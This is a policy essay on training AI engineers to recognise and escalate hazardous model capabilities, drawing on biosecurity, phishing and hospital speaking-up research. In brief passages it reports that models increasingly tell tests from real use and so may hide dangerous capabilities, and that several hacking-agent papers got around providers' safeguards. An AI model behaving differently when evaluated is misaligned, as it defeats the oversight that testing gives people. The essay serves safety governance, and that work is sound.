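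Employees click on phishing links because they are busy, while a scientist planning an experiment has much more time to think, which is a reason to expect better results from biosecurity training. But phishing trainers have nearly every other advantage: the mistake is clear, feedback comes within seconds, employees practice every month, and their careers don't depend on clicking the link.

The same caution applies to the success of the reporting button. Reporting a strange e-mail takes a second and accuses an unknown criminal. A researcher who reports a worry about a project may be accusing their own supervisor, and a button would not make that less frightening.

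Biosecurity trainers could still use the method of the phishing trials. A biosafety office could send laboratories a fictitious request from a stranger for a strain or an unpublished protocol, and record how many people checked who was asking or told the office. If it trained a randomly chosen half of the laboratories first, it could measure the effect on behaviour in a controlled way without waiting years for a real case. The request would have to be harmless if fulfilled, and the office would need to warn staff in general terms that such tests take place, as the hospital did. The test would measure only one kind of vigilance, since a scientist who is suspicious of strangers may still overlook the danger in her own results.

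## What is known about machine learning researchers and hazardous capabilities

Some AI models turn out to have hazardous capabilities, meaning abilities that would materially help a person, or the model itself, cause serious harm. There is less research on how machine learning researchers handle these capabilities than on biosecurity training, and most of it consists of surveys and studies of published papers. The surveys suggest that many researchers consider misuse partly their responsibility, but the published papers suggest that few do much about it.

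### What handling a hazardous capability involves

Ravi, a hypothetical engineer at an AI company, trains a model to find faults in customers' software. He notices that it also writes programs that exploit those faults. He has to test this ability on a network cut off from the internet. He and his colleagues may then limit access, for example by offering the feature only to customers whose identity they have checked. They must also decide what to publish and whether to release the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers. If the launch is on Friday and the tests aren't finished, Ravi may also need to escalate, which means passing his concern to someone with authority to pause, restrict or review the work.

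The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from organisms across all domains of life, left out viruses known to infect humans so that the model would be less useful for designing one (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). Other researchers then trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. The developers had noticed the problem and acted on it, but anyone with a copy of a model can continue training it.

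Some of the researchers who tested Evo 2 now want to limit access to pathogen data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting newly created data into five tiers. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data on virus variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural ones. The paper describes the tiers as preliminary because nobody has yet worked out how much each type of data adds to a model's abilities.

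Testing models for hazardous capabilities is difficult because the result depends on the task. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In another study, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. A company that ran only the first test might conclude that its model was harmless. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous capability.

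Researchers at Microsoft found a weakness in the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they kept it confidential while they worked with suppliers and biosecurity organisations on a fix, and published only once the fix was widely in use. They took this procedure from computer security, where researchers commonly tell a software maker about a fault before the public.

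### Computer security researchers who build hacking agents

AI agents are systems in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions. Some security researchers build agents that break into computer networks, usually to help the owners find weaknesses, but a criminal could use the same agent to attack someone else's network. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers that introduced such agents between 2023 and 2026 and recorded which precautions each paper described.

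| Task | What the paper reported | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent could be misused | 31 of 54 (57%) |
| Noticing | Better models would make misuse easier | 2 of 54 (4%) |
| Testing | At least one measure to keep the experiment under control | 49 of 54 (91%) |
| Limiting access | Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 4 of 54 (7%) |
| Publishing | Advice for defenders, general or specific | 17 of 54 (31%) |
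| Reporting | Telling the model's provider how the researchers got around its safeguards | 0 of 9 that did so |

Almost all the machine learning researchers took steps to protect the experiment, but far fewer tried to protect the public. Life scientists similarly think about biosafety much more readily than biosecurity. The similarity may be because researchers are embarrassed immediately if an agent escapes from a test network, but may never learn that a stranger has misused their code.

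Happe and Cito emphasise the gap between the 57% of papers that recognised misuse and the 15% that reported a concrete step against it. The 15% excludes papers that gave only general advice to defenders, such as keeping systems up to date. Including them would raise the figure to between 31% and 39%, still well short of 57%. Some researchers may also have taken precautions that they didn't write down. Three teams contacted a model's provider about dangerous capabilities they had seen, which shows that escalation to an outside company is possible, though uncommon.

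Language-technology researchers who study attacks on models seem to mention misuse even less. Most of the papers sampled in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) did not discuss it, and some said their work carried no inherent risk.

### What researchers say about misuse

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports the first detailed survey of language-technology researchers on dual use. The survey ran from April to June 2022, some months before ChatGPT made the subject familiar to the public, and was advertised on social media and mailing lists. Of the 256 people who began it, 48 finished, most of them academics in Europe and North America.

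In a survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% of respondents said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Asked how they prevented misuse of their work, respondents most commonly said they took no steps (31.8%). Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, although nobody explained how to identify one. Respondents mostly considered misuse while thinking up a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

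Because only 48 people completed the survey, the 46% figure could be anywhere from about 32% to 60% among similar researchers (95% confidence interval). Those who finished the 23 questions on dual use were probably also more interested in the subject than the 208 who gave up. The figures are early, tentative evidence that researchers' actions don't match their concern, and the later audit of hacking papers supported this with better evidence.

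Later surveys have been either small or broad. In October 2024 Emiel van Miltenburg asked a mailing list of 400 to 500 text-generation researchers about dual use and received 23 replies. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) summarises the replies, which mention disinformation, scams, impersonation, cheating by students and models' energy use. Weapons and hacking are not among the main issues it lists. Two respondents saw little point in the question, and one of them compared it to asking about the negative effects of a hammer or a kitchen sink.

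That objection has some merit, because a definition of dual use that covers every unwelcome consequence doesn't help anyone decide what to test. Van Miltenburg used a broad definition, while Kaffee and colleagues counted only deliberate, harmful reuse. A course on hazardous capabilities would need a much narrower definition than either, or participants could spend their time discussing plagiarism and energy use.

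*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey. It collected 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024 from a random selection of nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers. The response rate was 7.6%. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, 10.6% of respondents gave answers about malicious use, the most common category. Another 9.9% wrote about incorrect or inappropriate use, and 3.4% about existential risk.

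These percentages don't measure awareness, because someone who answers "jobs" may know a great deal about biological weapons but think unemployment more likely. The answers about misuse were also vague. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, few respondents said what kind of misuse they had in mind. Scientists who had heard of the bird flu controversy but saw no connection to their own work were similarly vague.

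Two-thirds of the respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects in the world. So, as in biology, a course that mainly told researchers to care would tell many of them what they already believe. But O'Donovan and colleagues also find some signs that researchers divide responsibility, with scientists answering for the research and society for its uses. Some respondents may have agreed that "the people who create AI systems" are responsible while thinking of someone other than themselves.

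Knowledge of technical safety work seems patchy as well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to core safety concepts. It also cites 2022 interviews with about 100 AI experts, in which machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by people in their own field.

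### Developers of biological AI models

The survey most relevant to hazardous capabilities covered people who use and develop protein design software. Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories, ran it in November 2024 to inform a reply to the US government. It received roughly 54 responses, about three-quarters of them from people at a conference in Denmark who scanned a code on the auditorium screen.

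Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) report in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* that most respondents were at least moderately familiar with biosecurity and felt confident judging the risks of their own work. About half had come across a published article whose safety or security implications worried them. Curtis and colleagues conclude that these researchers could contribute a lot to policy.

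They probably could, but nobody tested whether their confidence was justified. Someone who is excellent at judging whether a designed protein will fold can still be poor at judging what else an attacker would need. The questionnaire also defined biosecurity before asking people whether they were familiar with it. A better check would be to ask them to judge a mix of risky and harmless projects, as suggested earlier for biosecurity students.

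Most respondents did not believe developers' safety reasons for restricting access to protein design tools. Some suspected that Google DeepMind had commercial motives for withholding the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts the effects of mutations. Others objected when *Nature* published DeepMind's AlphaFold3 paper without the model's code. After an open letter from scientists, a DeepMind employee announced that the company would release AlphaFold3's weights within six months.

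This distrust is a serious obstacle for training, because a lecturer who asks researchers to withhold a model may sound like a company protecting its product. Some South African scientists reacted similarly to the dual-use seminars, which they saw as serving American interests. More facts about pathogens wouldn't remove the suspicion. It might help to cite cases where a developer restricted something against its own interests, or where outsiders had checked the reasons for a restriction.

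Developers in this field are also far behind the large AI companies in safeguarding their models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that, among notable models, 95% of the leading general-purpose language models had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of other biological AI models. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading biological tools, which found that 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source and that tools with more potential for misuse were no less accessible than the others. Many developers have good scientific reasons for openness, since others can't reproduce or improve a model they can't inspect. Small academic groups may also lack the staff to check who is asking for access.

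### Courses in computing ethics and AI safety

Many computer science departments teach ethics within their technical courses. Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto reported in 2022 that students became more interested in ethics, and more confident about dealing with ethical questions, after taking these modules. These changes in attitude and self-assessment count as learning rather than behaviour, since a student who feels confident may still release a model without testing it.

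Most such modules also cover much more than hazardous capabilities. It is reasonable for them to spend more time on privacy, bias and accessibility, which come up in nearly every computing job. But a good result from a module on biased hiring software is weak evidence that students would recognise a model that helps someone attack a hospital's network.

AI safety courses and fellowships are more relevant. Their organisers usually report how many participants finished, how satisfied they were and where they went to work. Job choices are more informative than satisfaction scores because they are a form of behaviour. However, participants chose to apply, and organisers often chose among the applicants, so some might have taken the same jobs anyway.

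Suppose a course accepts 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of those accepted work on AI safety two years later. The course changed five careers if 35 of them would have done so anyway, but 30 if only ten would have. The organisers would see the same 40 in both cases, but they could learn more by choosing at random among similarly qualified applicants and following both those accepted and those rejected. Even that would show only whether the course recruits people to safety work, not whether it changes what ordinary engineers do when they find a problem.

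Working researchers seem to have little access to teaching about misuse. When Kaffee and colleagues asked what support institutions offered, respondents mostly named ethics boards, although courses and training material were also options. Rosetta Commons (2025) describes a biosecurity fellow's year of running workshops for protein designers and discussing what makes a tool risky. The fellow reported learning a lot about the researchers' views, but it is unknown whether the researchers learned anything.

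### The impact statements of 2020 and what replaced them

A requirement reaches people who would never sign up for a course. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required all authors to include a section on the broader consequences of their work, both good and bad. Official guidance on the section was limited, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021).

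*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, often with the words "not applicable". The rate was 25% for theoretical papers, whose authors were allowed to opt out, and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Authors used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model.

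Some authors took the task seriously, and Ashurst and colleagues think the requirement could encourage reflection. But authors had little reason to dwell on harms, because they were writing for the people who would decide whether to accept their paper. Reviewers could also flag ethical concerns, though this had consequences for very few papers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. Four were rejected, and seven had to revise their statement or remove problematic data.

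In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, which asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative impacts. Authors still complete a checklist, and *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), a paper comparing statistical models, reproduces the current questions. Authors can answer that their work has no societal impact if they explain why. To justify its answer on positive and negative impacts, the paper describes its analysis ("a deep benchmark analysis") and names no impact of either kind. Its subject may well be harmless, but the example shows that researchers can complete the checklist without addressing the question.

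Security conferences have recently become stricter about ethics. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six conferences and found that all six reserve the right to reject papers that handle ethics badly. USENIX Security also requires authors to list what they did to reduce harm or state which risks remain. Most of the 54 hacking papers came before these rules, so repeating the audit in a few years could show whether the rules made a difference. The new audit should focus on what authors did with their code and whom they told, because the number of ethics sections will rise as soon as conferences require them.

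### What authors changed after a reviewer objected

The best evidence on behaviour comes from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. Reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026. They traced 446 that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere, and read both versions to see what had changed.

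| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors in the third group had, for instance, removed information that identified people, added safety tests or restricted access to data. The 17% may overstate the effect of the flags, because some of these authors would have improved their methods anyway and nobody compared them with authors whose papers weren't flagged. It may also understate the effect, because nobody traced another 1,411 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn. Some of those teams may have abandoned their projects because of the criticism. If one in ten did, that would be 141 projects, nearly twice as many as the 76.

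Many of the flags did not concern hazardous capabilities. They covered six categories, including privacy, discrimination and the treatment of research participants, and some of the objections were probably mistaken. The study is therefore evidence about how machine learning researchers respond to ethical criticism in general.

Nishi and colleagues also read 25 full review histories. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. Three of the 25 authors agreed to an interview, and one called peer review "really about an editorial process". By the time a reviewer sees a paper, the team has usually collected the data and run the experiments, so the text is easier to change than the research. Life scientists described the same problem when they said that dealing with risky information took the most effort at the writing stage.

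The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. As with reports to a biosafety officer, the rise could reflect more submissions, more worrying research or more attentive reviewers.

### Reporting channels and legal protection

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of these plans are voluntary. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that in the United States, outside testers depend on the companies for access, and developers have no obligation to act on what testers find.

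The companies' documents cover model testing in much more detail than staff training, though some describe reporting channels. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI published its own policy on raising concerns the same month. Earlier that year, critics had attacked OpenAI's exit agreements, under which former employees risked losing their shares if they disparaged the company. The written policies don't show how many people use the reporting channels or what happens to them afterwards.

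California has turned some of these promises into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As signed in September 2025, the act forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish certain employees for reporting that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

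The monthly updates are sensible, because people who hear nothing after a report may not bother to make another. The law's main weakness is that it protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ravi builds a product, so he may not be covered, even though he was the one who noticed the problem. Other Californian law protects employees who report suspected illegal conduct, but a dangerous capability in an unreleased model isn't necessarily illegal.

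The European Union's AI Act deals with training more directly. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. Neither version specifically requires practice in recognising or reporting hazardous capabilities, so a general course on using AI tools sensibly could satisfy both. The Act also extends existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it.

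California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but places no similar duty on individual engineers. American biologists will soon face stricter personal duties, because the 2026 policy on high-risk research requires lead researchers to stop and report work that may fall under it.

### How the two professions differ

| | Life scientists | Machine learning researchers | Effect on training |
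|---|---|---|---|
| What someone could misuse | Organisms and materials, as well as published methods | Mostly files, which are easy to copy | Hinders |
| Whom to ask | Often an established biosafety officer | A newer safety team, or nobody | Hinders |
| Agreement on what is dangerous | Official lists of agents and experiments | Thresholds that vary between companies | Hinders |
| Employer | Often a university | A university, or a company racing to release | Both |
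| How often the question arises | Rarely | At leading companies, often with each new model | Helps |
| Who does the work | Mostly people | Increasingly AI agents | Both |

Developers can do very little to reverse the release of a model's weights, because copies may be on thousands of computers by the next morning. A laboratory that regrets sharing a strain can at least ask for it back, and the recipient needs equipment and skill to use it. This difference makes a lapse more serious for AI developers, so training has to reach engineers before release. Until release, though, a company can control and record access to a model more precisely than most laboratories can track a tube in a freezer. Biology also still has a physical barrier, since someone with a dangerous design must turn it into a working organism.

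Biosafety officers were common long before biosecurity courses began, so a lecturer could usually tell scientists whom to call, even if that person knew little about misuse. An AI researcher at a small university group may have only an ethics board that deals mainly with how research participants are treated. Training researchers to escalate concerns is of little use if nobody has the authority to receive them.

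The content of the training is also harder to settle. Chan and colleagues write that developers and policymakers have not established clear, consistently applied boundaries around the model capabilities that create the greatest biological risks. An engineer may learn a threshold at one company that doesn't apply at the next. Biologists argue about their lists too, but a nervous doctoral student can at least refer to one.

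Competition affects companies and universities differently. A scientist fears that another group will publish first, while an engineer who wants to delay a launch may have to ask hundreds of colleagues and the company's investors to wait. But a company can require training for everyone, build a test into the release process and check whether people ran it. A university can seldom do this with independent-minded professors. Many researchers work in both settings. At NeurIPS in 2020, 39% of papers had at least one author from industry.

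The greatest advantage some AI researchers have over biologists is probably frequent practice. Most biologists may wait years before they face a dual-use decision, whereas a specialist team at a large company that tests each new model for hazardous capabilities can apply its training within weeks and see what it missed. But a researcher who makes image recognition more efficient may never encounter a hazardous capability, and would forget a course on the subject as easily as a plant scientist would forget biosecurity training.

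The increasing use of AI agents could change who needs to notice a problem. Agents may coordinate several biological tools across a project, from planning experiments to running automated equipment, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Chan and colleagues explain that connecting a model to tools can also give it abilities it lacks by itself. An engineer who tested only the model might therefore wrongly conclude that the whole system was safe.

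An engineer who assigns 50 experiments to agents in the evening and reads a summary in the morning has far fewer chances to feel uneasy about the work than a doctoral student who runs an experiment by hand, however well trained the engineer is. Developers can instruct every agent to flag certain results, and agents keep detailed records that a person can check later. Those instructions will work only if the agents follow them and the engineer who reads the flags has the time and authority to stop the next run.

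## Which training formats could change machine learning engineers' behaviour

Nobody seems to have tested whether training changes what machine learning engineers do when a model turns out to have a hazardous capability, so a company choosing a format has to rely on evidence from hospitals, laboratories and offices. That evidence is strongest for rehearsing how to report a concern and for discussing a team's own projects with its manager present, and weakest for online modules, which are the easiest format to roll out.

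| Rank | Format | What it could change | Best evidence on behaviour | Inferred from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rehearsal of the reporting channel | Escalating a concern | Mixed results in simulations; staff kept using an easy way to report e-mails | Hospitals, computer security |
| 2 | Team discussion with the manager present | Raising doubts within the team | Large changes in attitude, few in written practice | Research laboratories |
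| 3 | Practice on unfamiliar cases with feedback | Noticing and testing | Better judgement in some courses, no clear effect in a small trial | Research ethics |
| 4 | Checklist at project milestones | Testing on time | Fewer errors in medicine, some empty answers at a conference | Medicine, partly machine learning |
| 5 | Showing staff what colleagues believe | Mentioning a worry | None yet | Social psychology |
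| 6 | Discussion seminar | Talking about misuse | Little effect on judgement | Research ethics, hospitals |
| 7 | Single lecture | Recognising the subject | None | Biosecurity |
| 8 | Online module | Knowing the rules | No detectable benefit from a yearly course | Computer security |

Rehearsal ranks slightly above team discussion because several studies of it measured what people did. Those studies had conflicting results, so a reader who cares more about consistency might prefer team discussion. Only the judgement on checklists draws on evidence from machine learning.

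### Online modules and lectures

An online module on the company's own rules could teach an engineer which test results count as alarming and whom to tell, but the evidence that people then act differently is weak. The yearly security course at the Californian hospital system had no detectable benefit. In a study of 2,000 university employees, reviewed by Ho and colleagues, Back and Guerette found that people who had completed a course clicked on phishing links more often, though the two researchers had not assigned people to the course entirely at random.

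The most favourable result in that review is from Kweon and colleagues, who studied 7,089 Korean organisations and found fewer security incidents at those that spent more time on training. But organisations that train more probably also spend more on software and security staff, which could also explain the difference.

Training modules usually fail because people click through them. They may also make people overconfident. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* reports that this happened to some employees after phishing training. An engineer who has passed a quiz on hazardous capabilities may likewise assume that he would recognise one.

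There is no good evidence that biosecurity lectures changed what scientists did. But a lecture does get people into one room, and a good speaker can persuade them that the subject is serious. It could also introduce the person who receives reports, which makes it easier to call that person later.

### What a lecture leaves an engineer able to do

Ravi, the hypothetical engineer whose model finds faults in customers' software, is running the last tests a week before release. In one test, the model tries to break into ten practice computers. The previous version got into one, but the new version gets into six, which nobody expected.

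Three months earlier, Ravi attended a lecture on hazardous capabilities. He knows what the term means and remembers a story about a model that helped an attacker. The lecture was of some use. Without it, he might have taken the six as good news, because customers are paying for a model that understands attacks.

Ravi doesn't know whether six is too many. The model may also have seen solutions to these practice computers in its training data, in which case the score means little. He messages his manager, who is busy with the launch and replies that the test is probably broken. Ravi thinks that may well be true, so he makes a note to repeat the test after the release. Nobody has lied or hidden anything, and the model launches on time.

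A better lecture would have ended with the name of someone to call, and Ravi might have remembered it. But he would still have had to decide alone, during a busy week, that an uncertain result justified going around his manager.

### Seminars and practice on unfamiliar cases

In a discussion seminar, engineers would argue about whether to release a model like Ravi's. They would hear objections they hadn't considered and might find it easier to raise the subject later. However, the review by Katsarov and colleagues found that courses built around debating cases had little effect on judgement. Participants in the mousepox seminars also mostly commented as outsiders.

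Hospitals have had similar trouble getting staff to speak up. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) examined 14 attempts to make healthcare staff more willing to do so. In one, Coyle and colleagues used a filmed medical error and cases from the participants' own clinic to encourage reporting. Questionnaires showed no significant change in attitudes or behaviour, although people who came to more sessions changed more, perhaps because they were keener to begin with.

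A seminar could also give engineers an excuse to do nothing. For example, they might hear a respected colleague argue that a competitor will release the same thing next month. Some participants will reject the whole subject, like the respondent who wrote "Please don't ruin science" at the end of the survey by Kaffee and colleagues.

In practice exercises, which are more demanding, an engineer might receive ten sets of test results, some worrying and some harmless, decide what to do about each, and then learn what specialists decided. This should help engineers notice problems and choose the next test. Biosecurity teachers ran short of examples, but AI companies can reuse results from their own earlier models.

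The evidence for practice comes from practical courses in research ethics, though the small trial in Botswana found no clear effect. Phishing studies also suggest that people can practise without learning much. Hydari and colleagues found that clicking on one fake e-mail made people more likely to click on the next, and that the increase was larger when the two used similar tricks. If the training page had taught people to recognise the trick, a similar e-mail should have been easier to avoid than a different one. Pages that marked the warning signs in the e-mail seemed to slightly increase repeat clicking.

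A course on hazardous capabilities could fail even if its cases look realistic. Engineers might learn that high scores on hacking tests are alarming and still miss the danger in a chemistry model that gives unusually good advice on avoiding detection. The cases should vary widely, and the feedback should give the reasoning as well as the answer.

One objection to using realistic cases is that training could spread dangerous ideas, since a vivid example of how a model helped someone make a weapon might interest the wrong employee. The best reply is that engineers who build these models already have access to far more dangerous material, and that a course can teach the signs of a problem without including instructions for making a weapon. Companies could also adjust the level of detail for each audience. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024)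 proposes something similar for companies' reports to outsiders. Evidence of dangerous capabilities would go to governments, other developers and independent experts, while details of how a company trains its models would go only to governments.

This reply works well for a specialist team but less well for a course that thousands of people take, where a leak is more likely. Kolt and colleagues also concede that their categories overlap. Removing every sensitive detail from a case may remove what made it difficult, so engineers would practise on an easier problem than the real one.

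### Checklists at project milestones

A checklist reminds engineers to consider risks when a project starts, when model training ends and before release, so they don't have to rely on memory. Scientists in the 2022 survey by Greene and colleagues thought risky information was easiest to deal with at the design stage, so the reminder at the start of a project may be the most useful. Greene and colleagues suggest building checklists into the software that laboratories already use. Like the Dutch Quickscan, a short checklist could clear most projects quickly and leave more time for the few that need it.

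Kaffee and colleagues designed an eight-question checklist for language-technology researchers, drawing on medicine, where simple checklists were the most effective way to reduce human error. Five questions cover intended use and possible misuse, including surveillance, military use, oppression and disinformation. The other three cover what the researcher and the institution did to prevent misuse. None is specifically about hacking or biological weapons, and Kaffee and colleagues left out crime because it seemed too broad. Ravi could complete this checklist honestly without mentioning his six computers.

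It is easy to write a specific checklist question, such as "Did any test score rise by more than you expected?" It is harder to make people think before they answer. Some researchers submitting papers to machine learning conferences have completed a checklist without naming any possible harm. Critics cited by Kaffee and colleagues also worry that checklists move responsibility away from the people who create the software. A surgeon's checklist works partly because the items are concrete and a colleague in the room can see whether someone skipped one. An AI company could similarly have someone outside the team read the results before the release software allows the next step.

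At this point a checklist has become a rule, which is relevant to the objection that companies will offer training instead of rules. A company that has trained all its staff can point to the completion rate when someone asks why nothing obliges it to delay a dangerous release. The best reply is that companies need both. A rule against releasing dangerous models achieves nothing if engineers don't recognise a dangerous result when they see one, and training them to do so achieves little unless someone has to act on what they report.

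The reply is correct about what would work, but a company could still choose training alone, since training takes a few hours per person and a binding limit may prevent a launch. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also points out that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may not violate any law. Governments should therefore be wary of accepting staff training as a substitute for limits on release.

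### Showing staff what their colleagues believe

People sometimes keep a worry to themselves because they take their colleagues' silence as evidence that nobody else is worried, even when most of the team is. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A team could end it with little effort by running an anonymous survey and showing everyone the results. An engineer who knows that most colleagues would want to hear about an odd test score may be more willing to mention it.

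Greene and colleagues suggest measuring beliefs at one institution, presenting the results there and testing whether anything changes. This remains a proposal, but a company could try it with few new procedures. xAI's safety framework already provides for surveys of employees' views on future AI developments, a provision that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes as unique among the frameworks it rates. Those surveys cover topics such as capability gains, but a question about misuse would be easy to add.

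The format would fail where the worry is not widely shared. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers by Michael and colleagues, which Kaffee and colleagues cite, 59% agreed that it is unethical to build systems that are easy to misuse. An engineer might be reassured by that majority or notice that about two in five didn't agree. Sharing results about behaviour is riskier still, because telling people that nearly a third of their colleagues take no steps against misuse could make doing nothing seem normal.

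### Team discussions with the manager present

When a manager tells the team that she isn't sure how to judge a test result, others can admit the same with less embarrassment. The team can also agree in advance on what it would do, so nobody has to start the argument during launch week. In the laboratory trials by Plemmons and colleagues, discussions that included the professor greatly raised people's ratings of their group's conversations but left most written plans unchanged.

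Managers may matter even without a group discussion. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) ran a randomised trial in a global healthcare company, encouraging managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings and varying the topic. Meetings about employees' own needs made people feel safer voicing their ideas. Meetings about getting tasks done helped only in teams that already felt moderately safe. However, feeling safe is an attitude rather than a behaviour, and the trial concerned ideas in general rather than warnings about danger.

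Some hospitals have tried videos of senior staff as a cheaper substitute. According to O'Donovan and McAuliffe, nurses scored higher on speaking up after watching senior staff promise support and then drawing up action plans, while a control group's scores did not change. Another set of videos, in which senior doctors described their own difficulties, improved junior doctors' attitudes but not their behaviour in a practical test. The action plans may explain the difference, though the two studies differed in other ways.

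An AI team could discuss one of its own projects and ask what result would make it delay the release. The discussion should make a junior engineer more likely to tell the manager about a doubt. It would not help an engineer whose manager listens and then ignores the doubt, and a manager who dominates the conversation could make matters worse. The effect will also fade as people leave. One laboratory member told Plemmons and colleagues that groups would need to talk like this every six months or every year.

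### Rehearsing the reporting channel

Like a fire drill, a rehearsal of the reporting channel teaches engineers where to take a concern before they have one. The engineer writes a message about an invented result and sends it to the person who would receive a real report, and that person practises responding.

Evidence from hospitals on whether training makes staff speak up is mixed. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a study by Pian-Smith and colleagues in which anaesthetists spoke up more after a workshop and simulated operations. In another study, teams that had learned to ask questions and assert themselves did so more often than a control group during a simulated resuscitation. But *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) reports a randomised experiment with a similar workshop that found no significant improvement. Only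 a quarter of the participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthetist.

Healthcare has not solved the problem of getting people to speak up either, despite decades of effort. *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’* reports that this remains difficult even with many interventions. One reason may be that most programmes train only the person who speaks. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* found that the speaker's and the listener's behaviour both affected whether a message got through, and recommends training both equally. In debriefings after simulated emergencies, teams also felt less safe when the leader made negative judgements about them.

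Reporting a test result differs from challenging a surgeon because Ravi has days rather than seconds and can write instead of interrupting. In this respect, it is more like using the button for reporting suspicious e-mails, which employees kept using over long periods. At the American university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 43% of people who reported one fake e-mail also reported the next, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. Much of that gap probably exists because those who reported the first e-mail were already more conscientious, but some people do keep reporting when it is easy.

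AI companies already have channels for raising concerns, which engineers could practise using in training. OpenAI (2026) lists managers, human resources, compliance and legal staff, and an anonymous line that has been open 24 hours a day since April 2024. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy.

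A surprising score on an unreleased model doesn't clearly belong in any of Anthropic's three reporting channels. Nobody has misused the service or broken the policy, and an urgent result is more than a suggestion. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a named officer approves decisions about releasing models, so it would make sense to report the score to that officer. The normal testing process may well send such results to the officer already, and a drill would show staff whether it does.

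Some employees don't know their company's whistleblowing procedures. In interviews quoted by *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one insider said they were "not well-informed" about the procedures and uncomfortable about asking. Campaigns tend to pick striking quotations, but a drill that everyone attends would spare people from having to ask.

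Rehearsal could fail if it becomes an annual ritual in which everyone sends the same message and nobody reads it. It could also backfire if an engineer raises a real concern through the channel and gets no answer, because colleagues will hear about it.

### What a rehearsed route adds

Suppose Ravi's team had spent 45 minutes, two months before the launch, on a drill in which everyone reported an invented test result to the safety officer on duty. On the first attempt, nobody knew what to write because the form required them to name the rule someone had broken, so the company changed the form. Ravi's manager also practised receiving a report, and told the team that a launch date was no reason to hold one back.

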